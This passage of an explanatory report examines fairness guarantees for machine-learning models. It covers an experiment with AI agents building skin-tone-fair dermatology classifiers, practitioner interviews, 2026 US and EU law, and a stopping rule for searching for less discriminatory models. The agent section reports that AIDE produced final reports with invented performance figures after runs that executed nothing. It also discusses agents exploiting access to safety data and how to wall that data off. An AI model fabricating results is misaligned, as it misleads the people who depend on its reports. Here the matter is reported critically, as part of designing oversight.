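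They wrote four versions of the request, each more specific than the one before, and ran each agent seven times on each version. They then read the programs to see what the agents had done about skin tone:

| Request | AIDE's seven programs | MLZero's seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention fairness | None used the skin-tone labels | About half used skin tone as an ordinary input |
| Adds "Be fair towards skin tone" | None used the skin-tone labels | Balanced the diagnoses, without regard to skin tone |
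| Also names the gap to minimise | Three measured the gap and tried to reduce it | Two reported accuracy for each skin-tone group |
| Also suggests methods | All seven measured the gap and tried to reduce it | Two gave skin-tone groups different weights |

Even the programs designed to reduce the gap failed to do so. The researchers scored each model by AUC, the chance that it rates a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the darkest skin, AUC was often close to 0.5, and giving those images more weight didn't help. Every model the agents produced scored at least 10 points below a panel of dermatologists. Programs researchers had written by hand were also more accurate and fairer than the agents' programs.

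Because of a bug in AIDE, some runs finished without successfully executing any program, yet AIDE still produced final reports with made-up performance figures. Richter and colleagues had to fix the software before they could run the experiment.

Both agents used OpenAI models from 2025, mainly gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer agents would probably follow "Be fair towards skin tone" more often, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. The experiment also covered only one task and did not require either agent to use a component that guarantees fairness.

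Still, there is a good argument that machine-checkable constraints become more useful when a person no longer writes each step. As the proof showed, even malicious training code can't raise the rate of unfair models above δ if it never sees the safety data. An agent could take over candidate selection while the hospital runs the safety test itself. The hospital wouldn't have to read the agent's code or trust its report, and invented performance figures couldn't help a model pass.

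This works only if the agent can't access the safety data. These agents improve their programs by checking how well each one performs on held-out records. If those are the safety records, the final test no longer means much. The hospital should keep the safety data where the agent can't read it and limit how many models the agent may submit.

The limit matters because an agent can produce candidate models with almost no effort. AIDE's 28 runs had up to 20 steps each, enough for 560 models. Suppose a bank let an agent submit up to 560 models, told it only that each earlier one had failed, and stopped at the first pass. With the earlier correction for repeated attempts, the model in the approval example would need 2,142 people per group in the safety data, compared with 877 for a single attempt. A more capable agent doesn't remove this problem, and may make it worse if it is better at exploiting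 feedback.

As in the lending example, the hospital would also need to require a minimum accuracy, because a model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 for both light and dark skin and therefore no gap. The test images in this experiment came from a different collection than the training images, so a safety test on held-back training images would have guaranteed nothing about the test images.

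Like the benchmark tests, this argument supports a final check more than it supports the Seldonian Toolkit in particular, since an agent could train the models with any library. Someone who delegates everything else to an agent should still write the constraint themselves. When the request said only to be fair towards skin tone, none of AIDE's programs measured the difference between skin tones, so a constraint written by the same agent might well have left skin tone out.

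## Workplace interviews and law: who sets the requirement and who answers for it

A component that guarantees fairness can't run until someone supplies a constraint, a limit, a δ and a column that records each person's group. Many practitioners interviewed about their ordinary work describe teams where nobody supplies these. The interviews cover fairness work in general rather than components with guarantees, so they show whether workplaces are ready for such a component but not how well it would work there.

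### Turning a concern into a requirement

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects across 23 countries. Their invitations didn't mention fairness, so the sample shouldn't be skewed towards people who already cared about it.

Some participants had little idea what fairness meant. One said, "first time I hear about fairness", and another thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The interviewers gave a definition and an example to people who didn't know the term, which may have shaped their later answers.

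| What participants described | Number (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Collecting fairness requirements by talking to supervisors, experts, clients or colleagues | 10 |
| Collecting them by inspecting and correcting the data | 11 |
| Putting fairness concerns into measurable or documented form | 3 |
| Having no official record of fairness requirements | 10 |
| Using metrics that compare groups or individuals | 3 |
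| Leaving fairness out when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines | 16 |

Even the written requirements were often unsuitable for a safety test. One participant's team required that a model "shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". This specifies the groups to compare but sets no limit on how much the results may differ between them, so no test could decide whether a model meets it. Another participant agreed with the finance department to exclude "special abilities" from the model's inputs, but this doesn't control how the model treats people.

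Where teams kept no official record, requirements passed from person to person in meetings. A component that guarantees fairness would improve on this, because its code contains the constraint and its limit, δ. But the code wouldn't explain why someone chose a limit of 0.15, and a new engineer would need to know that before changing the limit.

Most participants either did little or no fairness evaluation (12) or used ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, as a substitute (11). Another table in the paper gives these figures as 8 and 16, and the number who used group or individual fairness metrics as two instead of three. By either count, very few participants measured the quantities that a fairness constraint limits.

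These numbers are not an estimate of what banks do, because only three participants listed finance or banking as their field. Others worked on subjects such as wireless communication and remote sensing, where race and sex may not matter, and many participants were researchers.

### When fairness competes with other work

Of the ten participants who still considered fairness when it competed with other goals, six treated it as negotiable and four as a core value. One of the six would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness problems remained, while one of the four would extend the deadline.

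New features also usually took priority over fairness. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said it would lose priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement", and a third said there had been no trade-off because nobody had required fairness.

These last two comments are a good argument for writing fairness constraints into code. A manager can put off acting on a vague wish to be fair without anyone noticing, but has to make a decision when the software returns no model. The constraint helps only if someone with authority wants it, because otherwise an engineer can delete the line.

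Time for fairness work is also short in companies with many more resources. In *Fairness Practices in Industry*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report on interviews held in 2022 with 11 practitioners from seven large technology companies. All 11 built recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that a user sees. Nine spent roughly 5% of their working time on reducing bias, and the other two spent up to 10%. That is between two and four hours of a 40-hour week. Preparing data for the Seldonian Toolkit or investigating "No Solution Found" could easily take that long. The practitioners took turns on call to fix outages, but didn't treat fairness problems as emergencies.

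They also had to consider far more groups than the two or three in a typical fairness example; one spoke of "thousands of groups". Suppose a strict safety test compares approval rates across 1,000 groups, with a limit of 0.15 and δ = 0.05, and the largest observed gap is 0.05. The test would need about 2,120 people in each group, or 2.1 million in total, compared with 877 per group when there are only two. A company with billions of users could have that many suitable records, but its smallest groups might still have too few.

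### Missing protected attributes

Practitioners have lacked demographic data for years. In 2019, Holstein and colleagues published a study based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 machine-learning practitioners. As Boufaied and colleagues summarise it, researchers focused on algorithms and metrics, while practitioners put more effort into collecting data and had to check for bias with limited demographic information. This made the researchers' metrics hard to apply.

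Seven of the 11 practitioners in the study by Yan and colleagues said their companies didn't give them sensitive information such as race, gender and employment. Legal teams decided what data the practitioners could have and were mostly concerned with privacy and human rights. The law can also stop a company from collecting the data. American lenders, for example, generally can't ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. Some teams have the data but delete it because they think this makes the model fairer.

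Without a group column, the toolkit can't compute a constraint that compares groups. If only some people state their group, the test can run but may give the wrong answer. Suppose 40% of a bank's applicants state their sex. Among them, the model approves 50% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 5 points. Among everyone else, it approves 50% of men and 25% of women. The approval rate for all women is then

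0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 25% = 33%,

and the true gap is 17 points. With enough records, the model would pass a limit of 15 points because the test covers only people who answered the question.

A bank can instead estimate each person's group, for instance from their surname and address, but wrong guesses tend to hide differences between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and the model approves 50% of one and 30% of the other. If the bank guesses correctly for 80% of each group, regardless of whether the model approved them, the approval rates appear to be 46% and 34%. The gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20, so this model would also pass with enough data, but the guarantee would hold only for the guessed groups.

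It would be safer for a separate team to hold the protected attributes, run the safety test and limit the number of attempts, an arrangement similar to the one suggested for AI agents. The engineers would receive only a pass or a fail, so they would never see anyone's race or sex. However, the toolkit also uses the group column during training to look for a model that is likely to pass. Without that column, engineers would have to train in some other way, and their models would probably fail the test more often.

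### Dividing the work

Hoag and colleagues want domain experts to write the constraint and software engineers to connect the toolkit to the rest of the system. Engineers then don't have to decide what counts as discrimination.

Practitioners seem to want clear rules from someone else. Those interviewed by Yan and colleagues found their legal teams easy to work with, since "If they said no, then it is a clear No". Advice from the companies' fairness teams was harder to apply, and most practitioners could choose whether to follow it. One wanted fairness guidelines as clear as the legal ones, and a constraint with a numerical limit would be that kind of rule.

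Someone still has to make the judgement behind the rule. A constraint has to be ready before training starts, but the fairness teams usually gave feedback after the first version of a model was running with real users, so they would have to join projects much earlier. Some of the practitioners wanted this anyway.

Dividing the work may also leave nobody responsible for the result. A hiring manager might write a constraint that compares men with women and assume the engineers will check race, while the engineers assume the manager left race out on purpose. If the legal team approved only the use of the data, it may never have read the constraint. The model could then turn down most Black applicants even though each of them did their job.

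Responsibility for fairness is already unclear in many workplaces. de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a South American software company. They began by interviewing software testers, but found that data scientists, programmers and designers were all looking for bias in different parts of the products. This testing was mostly improvised. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, only four of the 26 participants said that managers helped interpret fairness requirements. The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

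A component that guarantees fairness could make this confusion harder to notice, though it wouldn't cause it, because everyone involved can cite the passed test. The division of work that Hoag and colleagues propose is reasonable if one named person with the authority to stop a release also checks that the constraint matches what the organisation promised.

### "No Solution Found" a week before release

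Suppose a bank plans to release a loan model in a week. The candidate model approves 50% of the 500 men in the safety data and 45% of the 500 women. The limit is 0.15 and δ is 0.05. As in the approval example, a strict test based on Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.182, and the output is "No Solution Found". The team has at least five options:

| Option | What happens | Who should decide |
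|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | The model needs 377 more people per group, if the observed gap stays the same | Whoever controls the release date |
| Loosen the limit | The model passes at 0.19 | Whoever set the limit of 0.15 |
| Raise δ | The model passes at about 0.33 | Whoever accepts the risk for the bank |
| Drop the component | The bank releases a model with no guarantee | Whoever required the guarantee |
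| Cancel the release | Loan officers keep making the decisions | Whoever is responsible for lending |

If 60 men and 60 women apply each week, collecting the extra data takes about seven weeks. Older applications would be quicker to get, provided they come from the same population. A second test also adds risk, so a team that wants to keep the total risk at 5% has to divide δ between the two tests before running the first.

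Loosening the limit is statistically sound if the bank keeps the same model, because the data support an upper bound of 0.182 with 95% confidence whatever the limit is. But the bank presumably chose 0.15 because it considered a larger gap unacceptable, and a failed test is no reason to accept one. Running the toolkit again with the looser limit is worse, because it could produce a new model with a larger gap.

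Raising δ to 0.33 means accepting up to a one-in-three chance of passing an unfair model. A team that raises δ whenever a model fails loses the original protection, because it sets its risk after seeing the result. Managers may also approve a higher δ more readily than a looser limit on the gap, since "δ = 0.33" sounds technical and a gap of 19 points sounds bad.

The engineers might find a sixth option, which is to replace the strict test with a t-test. Its upper bound is about 0.112, so the model would pass with the original limit and δ. With 500 people per group, this may be the most defensible quick solution. But it still changes the method after a failure, so the team should record it and have someone outside the project approve it.

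If the team drops the component and releases the same model, the bank loses its assurance, but nobody has shown that the model is unfair. Switching to a library that always returns a model could be worse, because the new model might have a larger gap and people outside the team might never hear about the refusal.

Cancelling isn't necessarily fair either. If this bank's officers are as biased as those in the first loan example, applicants would be better off with the model that failed the test.

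The interviews suggest that many teams would drop the component, since 16 of the 26 participants left fairness out when it competed with other goals. This is only a guess, because many of those teams had no explicit fairness requirement. A written constraint might lead more of them to ask for extra time, as some participants already did.

### The law in late 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants are classed as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. The Act lets them use sensitive data such as race for this purpose, under strict safeguards, when other data isn't enough. It sets no numerical limit on the gap in outcomes between groups. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025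 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so developers need to check which date applies.

American law has long recognised disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with it (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Two groups that want to restore the old protections sued on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026), in the second lawsuit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid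 To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still covers disparate impact in employment. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that an employer can lose even after showing that a practice serves a business goal, if the plaintiff proves that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal without undue hardship. Some courts have required the alternative to be equally effective, while the federal employment regulator has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). None of these laws treats a statistical guarantee as proof of compliance, and no other jurisdiction seems to either, but a company could still use one as evidence that it took care.

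### When to stop looking for a fairer model

An employer that wants to find a less discriminatory model before a plaintiff does can retrain its model. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order in which the program reads the records, so repeated runs can produce models with similar accuracy but different gaps between groups. The employer could keep retraining forever, and American law has no consistent standard for how much searching is enough. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when to stop.

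The expected benefit of training one more model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The employer knows neither number, but the method puts an upper limit on both. If the smallest gap so far is u, the improvement can't be larger than u, because a gap can't fall below zero. After t models (two or more), the chance of an improvement is at most

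p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds after every model, however many the employer trains. The employer can therefore check the result after each one and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee, whereas repeating a safety test until a model passes raises the chance that an unsafe model passes.

The employer stops when u × p falls below γ, which is the cost of training one more model divided by the value it places on reducing the gap by one unit. Suppose each model costs $100 to train and the employer values each percentage point off the gap at $1,000. Another model is then worth training only if it should reduce the gap by more than 0.1 points on average. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points and δ is 0.05, the limits are:

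| Models trained | Chance that the next is better, at most | Expected reduction in the gap, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.37 points |
| 452 | 2.0% | 0.10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.05 points |

The employer can stop after 452 models and show a court the calculation. The court might still object that $1,000 per percentage point is too little, since the method doesn't determine how much an employer should value fairness.

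The calculation requires the employer to fix the random training procedure in advance and not adjust it in response to earlier models. Every model it counts must also be accurate enough to use. The smallest gap that any model shows on the test records is probably due partly to chance, and Hays and colleagues assume that the contribution of chance doesn't shrink as the search goes on. If it did, the true improvement from another model could be larger than the calculation suggests.

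They tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage records. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 points among models trained in the same way, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. The rule generally led to training tens more models than necessary, and sometimes did worse. Each test used only 3,000 records, and lenders often have hundreds of thousands or more, so retraining would probably make less difference to their models.

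The resulting certificate covers only further retraining with the same procedure. Suppose an employer's procedure always produces nearly the same model, with a gap of 20 points. The employer could get a certificate, even though different inputs or another type of model might reduce the gap to 5 points.

A Seldonian guarantee has the opposite weakness. It would reject the 20-point model if the limit were 15 points and the test worked as intended, but it could pass a model with a 14-point gap even if an equally accurate model had a 5-point gap. A plaintiff could present the 5-point model as a less discriminatory alternative. An employer worried about both problems could search for the model with the smallest gap, then run a safety test on it with records not used in the search.
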